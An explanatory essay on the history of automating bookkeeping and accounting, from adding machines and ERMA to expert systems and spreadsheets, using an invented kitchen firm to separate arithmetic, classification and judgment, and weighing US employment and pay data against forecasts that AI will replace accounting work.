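# What the Slow Automation of Accounting Judgment Implies for AI Job Forecasts

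## What bookkeepers and accountants do, and what the job forecasts claim

Bookkeepers record what an organisation earns, spends, owns and owes. Accountants use those records to prepare financial statements, work out taxes, check the figures, and explain them to owners, lenders and the tax authorities. During the twentieth century, adding machines, punched-card equipment and then computers took over nearly all the arithmetic, but people still decided how to record awkward transactions and whether the finished books were right. Economists and AI researchers now disagree about whether artificial intelligence will take over those decisions. Accounting gives them a long record to study because the machines arrived early and governments counted the workers.

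### One firm's month

This section uses an invented firm, Marlow Kitchens, to explain the basic terms. It installs kitchens, employs a dozen people, owns a workshop, and has about 1,000 transactions a month: supplier invoices, customer payments, wages, fuel, and card fees.

Marlow's *ledger* is its full set of accounts, each a running total for one thing, such as cash, fuel or money owed to suppliers. The bookkeeper records every transaction in at least two accounts, with *debits* equal to *credits*. A debit raises an asset or an expense. A credit lowers an asset, or raises a debt, income or the owner's stake. When Marlow pays $80 for diesel, the bookkeeper debits Fuel $80 and credits Cash $80. Total debits across the ledger must therefore equal total credits, and accountants check this with a *trial balance*, a list of every account's balance.

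That test catches a figure that someone mistyped on one side only, but it misses an $80 fuel bill recorded in the Rent account, because the totals still agree.

On 1 March Marlow pays $12,000 for twelve months of insurance. Marlow keeps its books on the *accrual basis*, which means it records income when it earns it and costs when it uses up what it paid for, whatever the date of payment. On 1 March it still has a year of cover, so the bookkeeper debits an asset account called Prepaid Insurance. On 31 March the bookkeeper moves one month's cover, $1,000, from Prepaid Insurance to Insurance Expense, and does the same each month. By the end of December $2,000 of the asset remains. Recording the whole premium as a March expense would make that month's profit look $11,000 too low and each of the next eleven months' profit $1,000 too high.

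OpenStax's *Discuss the Adjustment Process and Illustrate Common Types of Adjusting Entries*, part of a free accounting textbook, works through the same entries for a six-month policy and explains why such adjustments need special attention. A bookkeeper normally makes an entry because a document has arrived, such as an invoice or a time sheet, but no document arrives when a month of insurance runs out. Insurance is paid for in advance, whereas Marlow pays for March's electricity after the bill arrives in mid-April, so the bookkeeper has to enter an estimate for March. Accountants call that estimate an *accrual*, and the spread-out premium a *deferral*.

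The second transaction is harder. On 12 March Marlow pays a builder $9,000 for work that the invoice describes only as "roof works, rear workshop". If the work was a repair, all $9,000 is an expense in March. If it was an improvement, the $9,000 becomes part of the building, an asset, and Marlow writes it down over the years it expects the work to last, a process called *depreciation*. Over fifteen years, that is $50 a month. If Marlow's profit for March would otherwise be $10,000, it reports either $1,000 or $9,950, and the trial balance agrees in both cases.

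Under US tax rules, according to the IRS, a payment is for an improvement rather than a repair if it makes the property materially better, restores it, or adapts it to a new or different use. Patching a leak is normally a repair. Replacing the entire roof would probably count as a restoration, since a roof is a substantial structural part. Turning the workshop into a showroom would be an adaptation (the IRS gives a nearly identical example). But a patch can also be an improvement if it fixes a material defect that was already there when Marlow bought the building. So two firms could have identical invoices for identical patches and properly record them differently, because only one firm's building had the defect when the firm bought it. The regulations don't define "material", and the IRS advises using "common sense and reasonable judgment".

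The agency lets firms avoid the problem for small sums. A firm without audited statements can choose to deduct items of up to $2,500 each, and a firm with them can deduct items of up to $5,000. Another option covers small businesses whose building cost $1 million or less, provided that the year's work on it stays within $10,000 or 2 per cent of that cost, whichever is lower. If Marlow's workshop cost $400,000, its limit is $8,000 and the roof exceeds it by $1,000. Thresholds like these replace judgment with arithmetic in the cases they cover, but the answers are rougher. The people who write the rules can therefore reduce the amount of judgment that accounting requires.

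In the first days of April, Marlow goes through its *month-end close*, the monthly routine of completing, reconciling and correcting the books so that the owner can have reports. *Reconciliation* means comparing two independent records and explaining each difference. Suppose the ledger shows $48,200 in cash and the bank statement shows $51,370. Subtraction gives the $3,170 gap, but explaining it takes longer. A supplier has not yet deposited a $3,200 cheque from Marlow, and the bank has charged a $30 fee that nobody entered in the ledger.

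A business may also have an annual *audit*, in which an auditor from an outside firm examines its statements and reports whether they are free of material misstatement. Marlow's bank, for example, might require one before lending for a second workshop. An auditor would probably ask about the roof, and photographs of the old one would help.

Bookkeeping and accounting involve three kinds of work. Arithmetic includes copying and adding. Classification means putting an item in the right account by a rule that someone could write down. *Accounting judgment* means making decisions about the books that the written rules do not settle without knowledge of the particular case.

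| Step | Insurance premium, $12,000 | Builder's invoice, $9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the payment, reduce Cash | Arithmetic | Arithmetic |
| Choose the account to debit | Classification: cover paid for in advance is Prepaid Insurance | Judgment: Repairs or Buildings, depending on the work and the roof's history |
| Set the period | Classification: twelve months, from the policy | Judgment: for an improvement, how long the work will last |
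| Work out the monthly charge | Arithmetic: $12,000 ÷ 12 = $1,000 | Arithmetic, for an improvement: $9,000 ÷ 180 = $50 |
| Match the payment to the bank statement | Arithmetic | Arithmetic |
| Justify the entry to an auditor | Classification: produce the policy | Judgment: explain why this was, or was not, a repair |

Any description of the job lists "choose the account to debit" as a single step, but that step is classification for one payment and judgment for the other. This makes it hard to divide a job's tasks into those a machine can do and those it can't.

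### Two occupations

US statistics divide this work between two occupations with about 1.5 million jobs each. A *bookkeeping clerk* records, classifies and reconciles transactions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* lists some college but no degree as the typical entry requirement, followed by on-the-job training, often beside an experienced clerk. An *accountant* prepares, interprets or audits financial records and usually needs a bachelor's degree, according to the bureau's *Accountants and Auditors*. Some accountants become Certified Public Accountants, licensed by a state board after a national exam and, typically, 150 semester hours of college courses, 30 more than an ordinary degree requires. Only a licensed accountant may file a report with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock-market regulator. The median accountant earned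 $83,680 in 2025 and the median clerk $50,670.

Bookkeeping clerks may correct small errors, such as copying mistakes, but they typically pass major discrepancies to senior staff, including accountants. At Marlow, the bookkeeper would probably enter the premium without help and ask an outside accountant about the roof.

It would be a mistake, though, to picture clerks as doing the sums and accountants as doing the thinking. Some bookkeepers run an organisation's entire books. O*NET's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, an entry in the Labor Department's database of occupations, has 28 tasks for the job, and they include coding documents, reconciling bank records and compiling budget data as well as totalling accounts. In the database's survey, 60 per cent of respondents in the occupation make decisions every day that affect other people or their employer's money or reputation.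 (The list also includes operating typewriters, with an importance of 87 out of 100, so it is perhaps not the last word on the modern office.)

### Exposure, bottleneck tasks and AGI

Much of the argument about AI and jobs starts from those task lists. *Exposure* is the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or speed up. Most later work uses the measure from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which covers large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. For each task in O*NET, human raters and an AI model judged whether access to such a system would at least halve the time a person needs, at the same quality. In the common scoring, a task gets 1 if the language model alone would be enough, a half if it would need further software around it, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks.

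Suppose that, of the 28 clerks' tasks, 20 scored 1, four scored a half and four scored 0. These scores are invented, but the calculation is the real one: 22 ÷ 28, or 79 per cent exposed. This does not mean that 79 per cent of clerks would be out of work, because Eloundou and her co-authors did not distinguish between helping workers and replacing them. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), who rebuilt the index with newer AI models in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, also warn that exposure is neither displacement nor a forecast of wages.

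They also found that the results depend heavily on the half point given to tasks that need extra software. On the 2023 scores, 5.5 million US workers are in occupations with exposure above one half if those tasks count for nothing, and 74.1 million are if the tasks count in full. No data can settle which weight is right, because the choice is how much credit to give software that firms have not yet built. Marlow's roof arguably belongs among these tasks. A chatbot given only the invoice cannot tell a repair from an improvement, but one with access to the purchase survey, the emails and the photographs might.

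An average also treats tasks as independent. A *bottleneck task* limits the output of the whole process however well the other tasks go. Even if software has posted 999 of Marlow's 1,000 transactions by April 1, the close has to wait until someone decides how to record the $9,000 roof cost. In practice, the bookkeeper might put the $9,000 in a holding account and send the owner a provisional profit figure, so the bottleneck doesn't hold up everything, but that figure could be wrong by nearly $9,000. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) build a model in which the qualities of tasks multiply, and conclude that exposure averages overstate job loss when tasks depend on one another in this way.

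*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) defines it more strictly for use in an economic model, requiring that for every kind of work, including physical work, some finite amount of computing can reproduce what a person does. Such an AGI could decide about the roof, but Marlow might still leave the decision to its bookkeeper if the computing cost more than the bookkeeper's time.

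Restrepo also uses "bottleneck" in a broader sense than a hold-up in one office. In his model, a type of work is a bottleneck if the economy's output cannot grow without limit unless the quantity of that work, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit. He gives energy production as a possible example and suggests that customer support and even judicial work may not qualify. So a task can delay Marlow's close every month even if the wider economy could grow without it. Except when discussing Restrepo's model, "bottleneck task" here means a task that holds up work in one office.

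People who forecast rapid job loss usually argue that AI can do most of the tasks in an office job, or soon will, and that firms will then need far fewer people. Official projections are much milder. The US government expects 6 per cent fewer bookkeeping clerks in 2035 than in 2025. But according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, such figures assume that technology will progress about as it has in the past, and AI may break that pattern.

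If a century of automation left accounting judgment with people, forecasts of rapid job loss may be leaving something out. An average of exposed tasks hides the few decisions that the rest of the work depends on, and those decisions may be what keeps people employed. But earlier machines needed someone to write the steps down first. An AI that could study the survey, question the builder and weigh the answers would not need written steps, so this history may not count against the forecasts.

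## Why the arithmetic was automated and the judgment was not

In 1880 the bookkeeper of a firm like Marlow Kitchens did every step by hand. He wrote each transaction in a daily journal, copied its debit and credit into the ledger accounts (called *posting*), added up each account, listed the balances, and looked for the mistake if total debits and credits didn't match. Over the next 120 years machines took over adding, then most of the copying, then checking the totals, but a person still had to decide which account a payment belonged in.

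### The machines in order

Adding machines came first. William Burroughs's machine and its rival the Comptometer, which added as the operator pressed its keys, both reached offices in the 1880s. Wootton's *The Comptometer and the Burroughs* traces their influence on American accounting up to 1915. The machines added the columns, but the bookkeeper still copied figures from the journal to the machine and from the machine to the ledger, and could miscopy at either point.

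*Posting machines*, which joined a typewriter to an adding machine, took over some of that copying. The clerk found the customer's ledger card, fed it in, and keyed the old balance and the new amount, and the machine printed the entry and the new balance. By 1930 most large US companies did their accounts on machines. The work was still slow: an experienced bookkeeper at Bank of America around 1950 could post 245 accounts an hour, according to *Banking automation*, a history by SRI, the research institute that later mechanised the job. The clerk still had to find the right card, which meant choosing the account.

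Punched cards removed the repeated copying. A clerk punched each transaction and its account number into a card once. A sorting machine grouped the cards by account, and a tabulator added and printed each group. According to a 2026 history by the journalist Lawrie Holmes in the magazine of the accountancy body ACCA, a 1928 IBM tabulator processed 100 cards a minute. At one card each, Marlow's 1,000 monthly transactions would take it ten minutes. But the sorter needed the account number on the card, so choosing the account became a separate job. In this job, which accountants call *coding*, someone writes the account number on the invoice before a clerk punches the card.

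The first computer to do routine office work was LEO (Lyons Electronic Office), built by the British catering company J. Lyons & Co. From 1951 it valued the output of the company's bakeries, and later it calculated wages. Payroll suited a computer well because pay depends on hours, rates and tax tables, and a program could work through all of them in order, including exceptions. Clerks still had to enter the hours, but no one had to carry trays of cards from one machine to the next, as they did with tabulators.

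In 1950 Bank of America, then the largest bank in the world, was struggling to process its cheques. It was gaining 23,000 cheque accounts a month, and its branches had to close by 2 p.m. to finish the day's posting. The established makers of business machines did not want to build anything for it, so the bank went to the Stanford Research Institute (now SRI), which developed ERMA, the Electronic Recording Machine, Accounting.

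SRI's engineers started with the cheques, which carried no account numbers. Customers could use any blank cheque. The bank also filed its accounts alphabetically, so each new customer meant reshuffling the list. At SRI's urging, the bank numbered its accounts and printed the numbers on the cheques in a magnetic ink that both people and machines could read. *ERMA Can Do It!* (Spicer, 2023) gives the eventual speed as ten cheques a second, with about one error in 100,000. SRI calls the prototype reliable and accurate, but according to Spicer it never fully worked, and General Electric had to redesign it before delivering the first production machine in 1959. The bank could print the account number in advance but not the amount, which the customer wrote by hand, so operators still had to key in the amounts.

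VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, went on sale in October 1979 and automated recalculation. Suppose Marlow's accountant treats the $9,000 roof as an improvement that will last fifteen years, which gives depreciation of $50 a month. If she changes fifteen to ten, the spreadsheet changes the figure to $75 and updates every total that depends on it. She can now see in a second how her judgment affects the profit, but she still has to decide whether the roof is an improvement and how long it will last.

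Rosati and Paulsson (2022), in a history of accounting systems, call the 1990s the "Integration Phase". In that decade, packages such as Sage and QuickBooks linked the ledger to payroll and stock records. The bookkeeper typed in a payment and picked an account from a menu, and the program posted both sides and kept the trial balance up to date. Larger companies bought software that connected whole departments, so a storekeeper who recorded a delivery of timber also created the ledger entry, without a bookkeeper. Somebody had to decide in advance which accounts a timber delivery affected, but that one decision covered thousands of deliveries.

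| Machine | What it took over | What it left to people |
|---|---|---|
| Adding machine, 1880s | Adding columns | Copying, choosing accounts |
| Posting machine | Printing the entry and the new balance | Finding the right card, keying amounts |
| Punched cards | Sorting by account, totalling | Coding and punching each transaction once |
| LEO, 1951 | Chains of calculation, such as payroll | Entering the hours |
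| ERMA, 1959 | Reading account numbers, posting cheques | Keying the amounts |
| VisiCalc, 1979 | Recalculating | Choosing formulas and assumptions |
| Accounting packages | Posting both sides, trial balance | Typing in documents, picking accounts |
| Company-wide software | Entries for events that other departments record | Setting the posting rules, handling what does not fit them |

### Why the sums were easy to hand over

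Addition has explicit rules, and they are the same in a bank as in a kitchen firm. Its inputs are digits, which a machine can handle once someone has put them into a standard form. That can take a lot of work. With ERMA, a bank had to change its cheques before a computer could post them.

Bookkeeping also had its own test for errors, which was centuries older than the machines. If debit balances count as positive and credit balances as negative, the sum of all the accounts should be zero. Each entry adds an amount to one account and subtracts the same amount from another, so the sum does not change. If a clerk debits $540 but credits $450, the sum becomes $90, and a machine can flag the error without any information about the business. Bookkeepers also knew that a difference divisible by nine suggests that someone swapped two digits.

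The sum is zero whichever two accounts the entry used, so the test cannot show whether they were the right ones. Suppose Marlow pays $540 to hire a van, and the bookkeeper debits Advertising instead of Vehicle Costs. Debits still equal credits, and the bank reconciliation works because the bank statement shows $540 going out but not what it was for. The profit is also right, since both accounts are expenses. The mistake will be found only if someone asks why a firm that ran no advertisements in March has an advertising expense, or if the owner tries to cut advertising and discovers that the money went on van hire.

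The trial balance also agrees when a transaction is left out, entered twice, or entered with the same wrong amount on both sides. Reconciliation catches most of these errors when cash is involved. Together, the two checks test amounts quite well, but neither checks what the amounts represent. Once accounting packages posted both sides automatically, the trial balance almost always agreed, so most of the remaining errors were ones it had never been able to catch.

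### Routine tasks, and knowledge that people cannot state

The economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave this pattern its now-standard description in 2003. They argued that computers replace people in *routine tasks*, whose steps someone can write down fully enough for a machine to follow, and help people in non-routine ones, such as solving unfamiliar problems or persuading a client. More recently, Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* (2025) uses accounting clerks as a leading example. In its account, programmers could turn recording transactions and reconciling bank statements into code, which left problem-solving that takes specialised knowledge. This slightly overstates what programmers could automate. Matching ledger lines to bank lines is routine, but explaining a line with no match can mean ringing the supplier.

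People cannot write down the steps of some tasks that they do every day. The usual explanation comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was recognising a face. Almost anyone can pick out a friend in a crowd without being able to say how, but a programmer writing if–then instructions needs to know how. A Bureau of Labor Statistics review of writing on automation describes how economists applied the same argument to service jobs, which need perception and common sense that such instructions capture badly.

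Marlow's insurance premium is entirely routine. The builder's $9,000 is not, but much of the difficulty comes from missing information rather than from what Polanyi described, knowledge that nobody can put into words. The IRS has a written test for defects that predate the purchase, and a trainee can apply it if a survey from the time mentions the leak, but better rules won't help if nobody recorded it. Autor and Thompson mention a simpler case, the expense claim. A professional can't fully delegate it because only the traveller knows why the expense arose, though the traveller could easily explain.

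Polanyi's point applies to the rest of the judgment. An accountant who has dealt with a couple of hundred building invoices may conclude from the photographs and the price that this was a new roof, without being able to say exactly why. A program that follows written steps cannot do this, but one that learns from examples might, since nobody has to state the steps for it. Like the accountant, it would still have to get the missing fact about the leak from somewhere.

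### The expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s

Accountants did try to write the judgment down, using programs called *expert systems* that stored a specialist's knowledge as if–then rules. The program's *inference engine* prompted the user for facts and linked one rule to the next until it reached advice. Some systems attached a degree of certainty to each conclusion, so a rule could be useful without always being true. AICPA's *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1987), a guide from the professional body of US accountants, contrasted this with ordinary data processing, which needed complete inputs and a fixed procedure. Expert systems were supposed to suit cases where the facts were incomplete and experts used rules of thumb.

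The guide's main example was ExperTAX, from the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand. Junior audit staff had been filling in long tax questionnaires without much thought for what the answers meant for tax planning. The firm encoded the expertise of more than thirty senior staff in over 3,000 rules, frames and facts, which ran on an ordinary office PC. The program chose each question based on earlier answers and could display the reason for asking it. One rule covered clients that used LIFO, an accounting method that treats the newest stock as sold first. If such a client also valued its stock at the lower of cost or market price, the program warned that the IRS might withdraw the client's permission to use LIFO.

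That is valuable to know, but it is more an obscure written rule than a judgment. Academics worked on harder problems, and *Expert Systems and AI-Based Decision Support in Auditing* (McCarthy, Denna and Gal, 1990) describes several of their systems. AUDITOR weighted various factors and added them up to assess whether a company had set aside enough for customers who would never pay. AUDIT-PLANNER dealt with *materiality*, which is how large an error must be before it matters to people reading the accounts. Its rules modelled the thinking of a single expert, which leaves open what to do when another expert disagrees.

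By 1991 the six largest accounting firms had 43 expert systems in use or in development. By the late 1990s they had stopped using them altogether, according to *The expert systems life cycle in AIS research* (Gray, Chiu and colleagues, 2014). Academics kept publishing on the subject for more than a decade after that, and the same study counted 315 papers between 1980 and 2011.

Some accountants blame the profession. Alan Sangster, an accounting historian who wrote about expert systems at the time, told Holmes that accountants may have resisted partly because they feared for their status. That worry appears in the AICPA guide, which discusses whether the public would think less of accountants once a program could reproduce their reasoning. The guide also warns that an accountant who overruled the system and turned out to be wrong might be in a precarious legal position. *The Adoption of IT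 in Management Accounting* (Sangster, 1994) surveyed UK management accountants and found that they knew little about expert systems and generally did not trust software to make their decisions more consistent. Their distrust could equally have come from resistance, ignorance or good sense.

Other industries dropped many of their expert systems too. Gill (1995) traced early commercial systems from all industries that were listed in a 1987 catalogue. Five years later about a third were thriving, and companies had abandoned most of the others or let them fall into disuse. *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, a survey of UK organisations, found very little use of the technology anywhere. Airlines and locomotive makers had no professional licence to protect, so professional pride probably explains only a small part of why accountants dropped expert systems.

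Gill found that most of the abandoned systems had met their technical and economic goals. He blamed their abandonment on managerial causes: users who did not accept the system, developers who left, priorities that shifted, and trouble moving from building a system to maintaining it. Outside accounting, the medical program MYCIN had also performed well, prescribing correctly in 65 per cent of test cases, against 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for the human experts.

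The causes described as "managerial" may include a technical fault, however. Somebody had to write every rule by hand and keep it current, and accounting rules change constantly. The AICPA guide reproduces an ExperTAX screen on bad debts, according to which the reserve method, which lets a firm deduct an estimate of future losses, normally yields larger deductions over time than waiting for each debt to go bad. In the Tax Reform Act of 1986, Congress abolished the reserve method for most businesses, starting with tax years that began after that December. The example was therefore out of date in the year the guide appeared.

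Connell described much of this as it was happening in *The current impact of expert systems on the accounting profession* (1987), drawing on a survey of more than 600 firms in Britain, the United States and Canada, of which 189 replied. Where progress was slow, it was usually because firms could not see a clear enough benefit. Developers kept finding that they could not model the full range of an expert's knowledge, so they scaled their plans down to small systems. Senior accountants, whose own knowledge was broad, were then unimpressed by how little these systems did. Connell also noticed that people forgive an expert's mistakes but expect software to make none.

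It seems fair to say that expert systems worked on narrow questions but rarely repaid the cost of maintaining them. The problem was mostly technical, since a method without hand-written rules would not have needed the same upkeep. The idea also continued after the name fell out of use. Sutton, Holt and Arnold (2016), in *The reports of my death are greatly exaggerated*, replied to Gray and his co-authors that accounting research on AI as a whole had only a lull in the late 1990s. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2018), in *How Much Automation Is Too Much?*, discuss a case study of one firm's audit software. New auditors found it empowering, but more experienced reviewers found it maddening because they couldn't go to the risky areas until they had signed off every minor document.

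### How much of the delay was about judgment?

The need for judgment was not the only obstacle to automation. Typing in invoices and coding everyday payments take very little judgment, yet clerks were still doing both long after ERMA. Holmes, writing 67 years after Bank of America received its first machine, lists data entry and reconciliation among the daily tasks that AI is now "set to" automate.

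Part of the reason is the inputs. A bank could impose a format on cheques because it printed them, and the American Bankers Association then made the magnetic characters an industry standard. Nobody could impose a format on Marlow's suppliers. Their invoices arrived on paper, in any layout, sometimes with a correction in biro, and a person had to read them before any program could start. Reading a scrawled "$1,140" illustrates Polanyi's point, since nearly every adult can do it and nobody can write out the rule, but it has nothing to do with accounting expertise. Autor and Thompson say something similar about tasks such as packing boxes, which need almost no training yet are at the frontier of automation. So some of the most junior work in the office, as well as some of the most senior, stayed manual because it relied on knowledge that people cannot state.

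The rest of the reason is cost. For most payments the coding rule is simple. Whatever Marlow pays the petrol station, for example, goes to Fuel. But someone has to set up these rules for each firm and connect the bank, the suppliers and the ledger. Suppose coding takes a clerk half a minute per transaction. For 1,000 transactions that is a little over eight hours a month, or about $200 at the median clerk's pay. Software that costs more than that a month to install and maintain isn't worth buying, however well it works. Bank of America could spread the cost over far more transactions. ERMA cost it about $10 million, and by 1966 its centres were handling more than 750 million cheques a year, so the whole cost divided by a single year's cheques would have been about 1.3 cents each.

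For a firm of Marlow's size, the twentieth-century record cannot show how much judgment alone held automation back, because reading and coding also stayed manual. Large companies are a better test because many have had their orders, deliveries and payments in one connected system since the 1990s. Their accountants still decide whether a debt has gone bad or a building has lost value. Missing inputs therefore explain less of the delay there than at a firm like Marlow's, and the judgment, or the lack of anyone able to write it down, explains more.

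AI would not affect all these causes of delay equally. Software that can read any invoice removes the input problem at once, and it also cuts the set-up cost if it can work out the usual accounts from past entries. To the extent that these two problems caused the delay, the past is a poor guide to how slowly the remaining work will be automated. But in the case of Marlow's roof, even a perfect reading of the builder's invoice would not supply the missing fact about the leak.

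## Jobs and pay in accounting since 1980

Since 1980, the number of bookkeeping clerks has fallen while the number of accountants has held up, roughly as one would expect if computers took over the arithmetic and left the judgment to people. But clerks' pay rose as their jobs disappeared, and there were fewer accountants in 2024 than in 2014.

Autor and Thompson estimate that the number of US bookkeeping clerks fell 31 per cent between 1980 and 2018, from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, based on the 1980 census and the Census Bureau's 2018 American Community Survey. Over the same period, clerks' average hourly pay rose 39 per cent after inflation, from $13.07 to $18.17. These averages are geometric means, which give very high earners less weight than ordinary averages do. Pay for all workers rose by roughly a quarter, so clerks went from earning about a fifth less than the average worker to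 about a tenth less.

Average pay can rise without any clerk getting a raise. Suppose a firm has one clerk earning $12 an hour and another earning $20, and software replaces the lower-paid clerk. Average pay rises from $16 to $20, but the remaining clerk still earns $20. Autor and Thompson tried to separate this effect from real raises across all occupations, but their estimates were too imprecise for them to do so confidently.

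Computers also took over many of the tasks of inventory clerks, who count and check stock. Unlike bookkeeping clerks, inventory clerks grew in number, from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 an hour to $12.43. Autor and Thompson attribute this to computers taking the easier part of the bookkeeping clerk's job and the harder part of the inventory clerk's. Two occupations can't establish that, and inventory jobs may also have grown because Americans bought and shipped far more goods in 2018 than in 1980. But the two cases do show that a list of automatable tasks drawn up in 1980 would have been a poor guide to either jobs or pay.

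The best available count of accountants in 1980 comes from IPUMS USA's *Codes and Frequencies*, part of a University of Minnesota project that distributes census records. Its 1 per cent sample of the 1980 census includes 11,239 accountants and auditors, which implies about 1.12 million nationwide. That may be slightly too high, because the sample may include people between jobs. Data USA's *Accountants & auditors*, which republishes American Community Survey data, lists 1.93 million in 2014 and 1.71 million in 2024. The 2014 and 2024 figures for clerks come from the same site's *Bookkeeping, accounting, & auditing clerks*.

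| People in the occupation, millions | 1980 | 2014 | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping clerks | 1.62 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| Accountants | 1.12 | 1.93 | – | 1.71 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 | – | 1.48 | – |

Autor and Thompson adjusted the occupation categories to keep them consistent since 1980, so small differences between their 2018 figure for clerks and the figures on either side of it don't mean much.

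The United States had about 2.74 million bookkeeping clerks and accountants in 1980 and 2.89 million in 2024, a rise of 5 per cent. Total employment grew by about 60 per cent over the same period, from roughly 99 million to 161 million. Bookkeeping clerks and accountants are therefore a much smaller share of the workforce than in 1980, which is easy to miss if one looks only at accountants.

### The story about spreadsheets

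Articles about AI and jobs often repeat the claim that the US has lost 400,000 clerks and gained 600,000 accountants since the spreadsheet arrived. The economics writer Tim Harford gives both figures in the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*, and credits Planet Money, a US public radio podcast. Memex's blog post *So is the spreadsheet an example of job-destroying automation?* quotes Harford dating them to the 35 years after VisiCalc's launch, or up to about 2014.

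*How The Electronic Spreadsheet Revolutionized Business* (Goldstein, 2015), Planet Money's radio version, tells the same story without the numbers. Allen Sneider, a Boston accountant who was VisiCalc's first registered owner, recalls that changing one figure on a paper spreadsheet could take a day. Once it took seconds, clients asked him to test one plan after another. Kestenbaum and Goldstein (2017) returned to the subject in a podcast episode, but its web page gives no source for the numbers either, and none of the sources in this chain names a dataset.

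Census figures show that the number of clerks fell by about 380,000 between 1980 and 2014, close to the claimed 400,000, while the number of accountants rose by about 800,000, well above the claimed 600,000. By 2024 the changes since 1980 were a loss of 450,000 clerks and a gain of 590,000 accountants. The claimed figures are therefore roughly right, though they fit 2024 better than 2014, the year they were meant for. The census figures don't isolate the effect of spreadsheets, because accounting packages and company-wide systems spread over the same decades.

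Other versions are wrong. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the number of accountants quadrupled in the 40 years after VisiCalc. That would mean about 4.5 million accountants, more than twice as many as the Census Bureau has found in any of these years.

### Bringing the figures up to date

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 1,532,400 bookkeeping clerk jobs in 2025, and Autor and Thompson give 1.11 million for 2018. The two figures come from different kinds of count, so the 38 per cent difference between them does not measure job growth.

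The American Community Survey asks households what work each person does and counts each person once. The bureau's figure is a count of jobs, and it is close to the result of the bureau's survey of employers, which put the number of clerks at 1,501,910 by mid-2024. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Statistical Abstract of the United States* (2002) explains that a count based on payrolls includes a person with two jobs twice. If Marlow's bookkeeper is on Marlow's payroll three days a week and a dentist's the other two, the household survey counts her once and a payroll count includes her twice.

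The Bureau of Labor Statistics also runs a monthly household survey. Its *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages* implies that 1.25 million people were working as bookkeeping clerks in 2025, almost 280,000 fewer than the count of jobs for the same year.

Second jobs can't be the whole explanation, however, because among accountants the number of people exceeds the number of jobs. The household survey implies that 1.77 million people worked as accountants in 2025, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1,579,800 accountant jobs in 2024. The totals for the two occupations combined are much closer, at about 3.0 million people and 3.1 million jobs. A likely reason is that some people who call themselves accountants in the survey are reported by their employers as accounting clerks. Because the work overlaps, both answers can be honest.

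The fairest continuation of the 2018 figure is therefore the 2024 one from the same survey, 1.17 million. Clerk numbers seem to have changed little since 2018, and the 5 per cent fall from 2014 to 2024 was slow. (Data USA labels that 5 per cent an *annual* rate. At that rate there would have been only about 720,000 clerks left by 2024.)

Full-time clerks fared worse. Their number fell from 1,112,000 in 2000 to 657,000 in 2019, then rose to 890,000 in 2025, according to FRED's *Employed full time*, a St. Louis Federal Reserve copy of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' household figures. The rebound is somewhat doubtful, because the series drops by 91,000 in 2024 and gains 112,000 the next year, which more likely reflects a small sample than real hiring. The bureau also warns that its 2025 averages aren't strictly comparable with earlier years because they leave out October, when a government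 shutdown stopped the survey. Still, clerk jobs have not visibly dropped in any of these counts since chatbots became common, at least up to 2025.

Pay has also kept up. The median clerk earned $50,670 in 2025, almost the same as the $50,980 median for all US occupations. Both medians rose 3.0 per cent from the year before, while accountants' median pay rose 2.4 per cent.

The clerks are getting old. Their average age is 49, and 39 per cent of them are between 50 and 64, while the largest age groups among accountants are all between 25 and 39. An occupation can shrink without dismissals if firms don't replace workers who retire, and the age pattern fits that. Low unemployment among clerks, 2.3 per cent in 2025 against 4.3 per cent for the whole labour force, is therefore weak evidence that the occupation is healthy, because the figure leaves out young people who would have become clerks in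 1985 but now do something else.

### Vacancies and the supply of graduates

Accounting firms and professional bodies have complained for several years of a shortage of accountants. UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology's Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage* cites a Bloomberg analysis of Bureau of Labor Statistics data that found 1.6 million accountants, 340,000 fewer than five years before. It also reports that the number of people taking the Certified Public Accountant exam was the lowest since 2006. The household survey put the number of accountants at 1.77 million in 2025, so the drop may have been partly temporary or partly noise.

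The sharpest rise in vacancies appears in a hiring report covered by the trade magazine article *Accounting talent shortage surges* (Cohn, 2026). The average company in the report had 17 open accounting and finance roles, up from five in 2025 and two in 2024, though a few large employers joining the sample could account for much of that rise. Employment at accounting, tax, bookkeeping and payroll firms has grown far more slowly. It rose 11 per cent between 2021 and 2025, according to FRED's *Employment for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services*, an index built from government data, and nearly two thirds of the increase came in 2022.

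The fall in student numbers is less in doubt. Friedman, Sutherland and Vetter (2024), in *Technological Investment and Accounting*, found that accounting majors fell from 22 per cent of US undergraduate business graduates in 1990 to 14 per cent in 2021, while finance majors rose from 10 per cent to 16 per cent. The usual explanations concern supply: dull work, long hours, and the extra courses that a CPA licence requires.

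Friedman and his co-authors found that the median accounting major went from earning about $5,000 a year less than the median finance major to $17,000 less, over roughly the decade in which the share of accounting majors fell fastest. This suggests that the problem was not only that too few people wanted to be accountants, since employers would then have had to bid up their pay. Students seem to have responded to the pay gap. In states where it widened, fewer students chose accounting in the following years and more chose finance.

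The paper attributes this to software. It matches 2009–2019 Census Bureau data on workers with a business degree to government figures on each industry's software spending. When an industry raised that spending by 11 per cent, a typical year's growth, its employment of finance majors rose by 2.4 per cent, of other business majors by 1.7 per cent, and of accounting majors by only 0.8 per cent. Pay for accounting majors fell slightly as software spending grew, while pay for finance majors rose. The pattern held in comparisons of people working under the same state licensing rules in the same year, and after allowing for industries' spending on other equipment.

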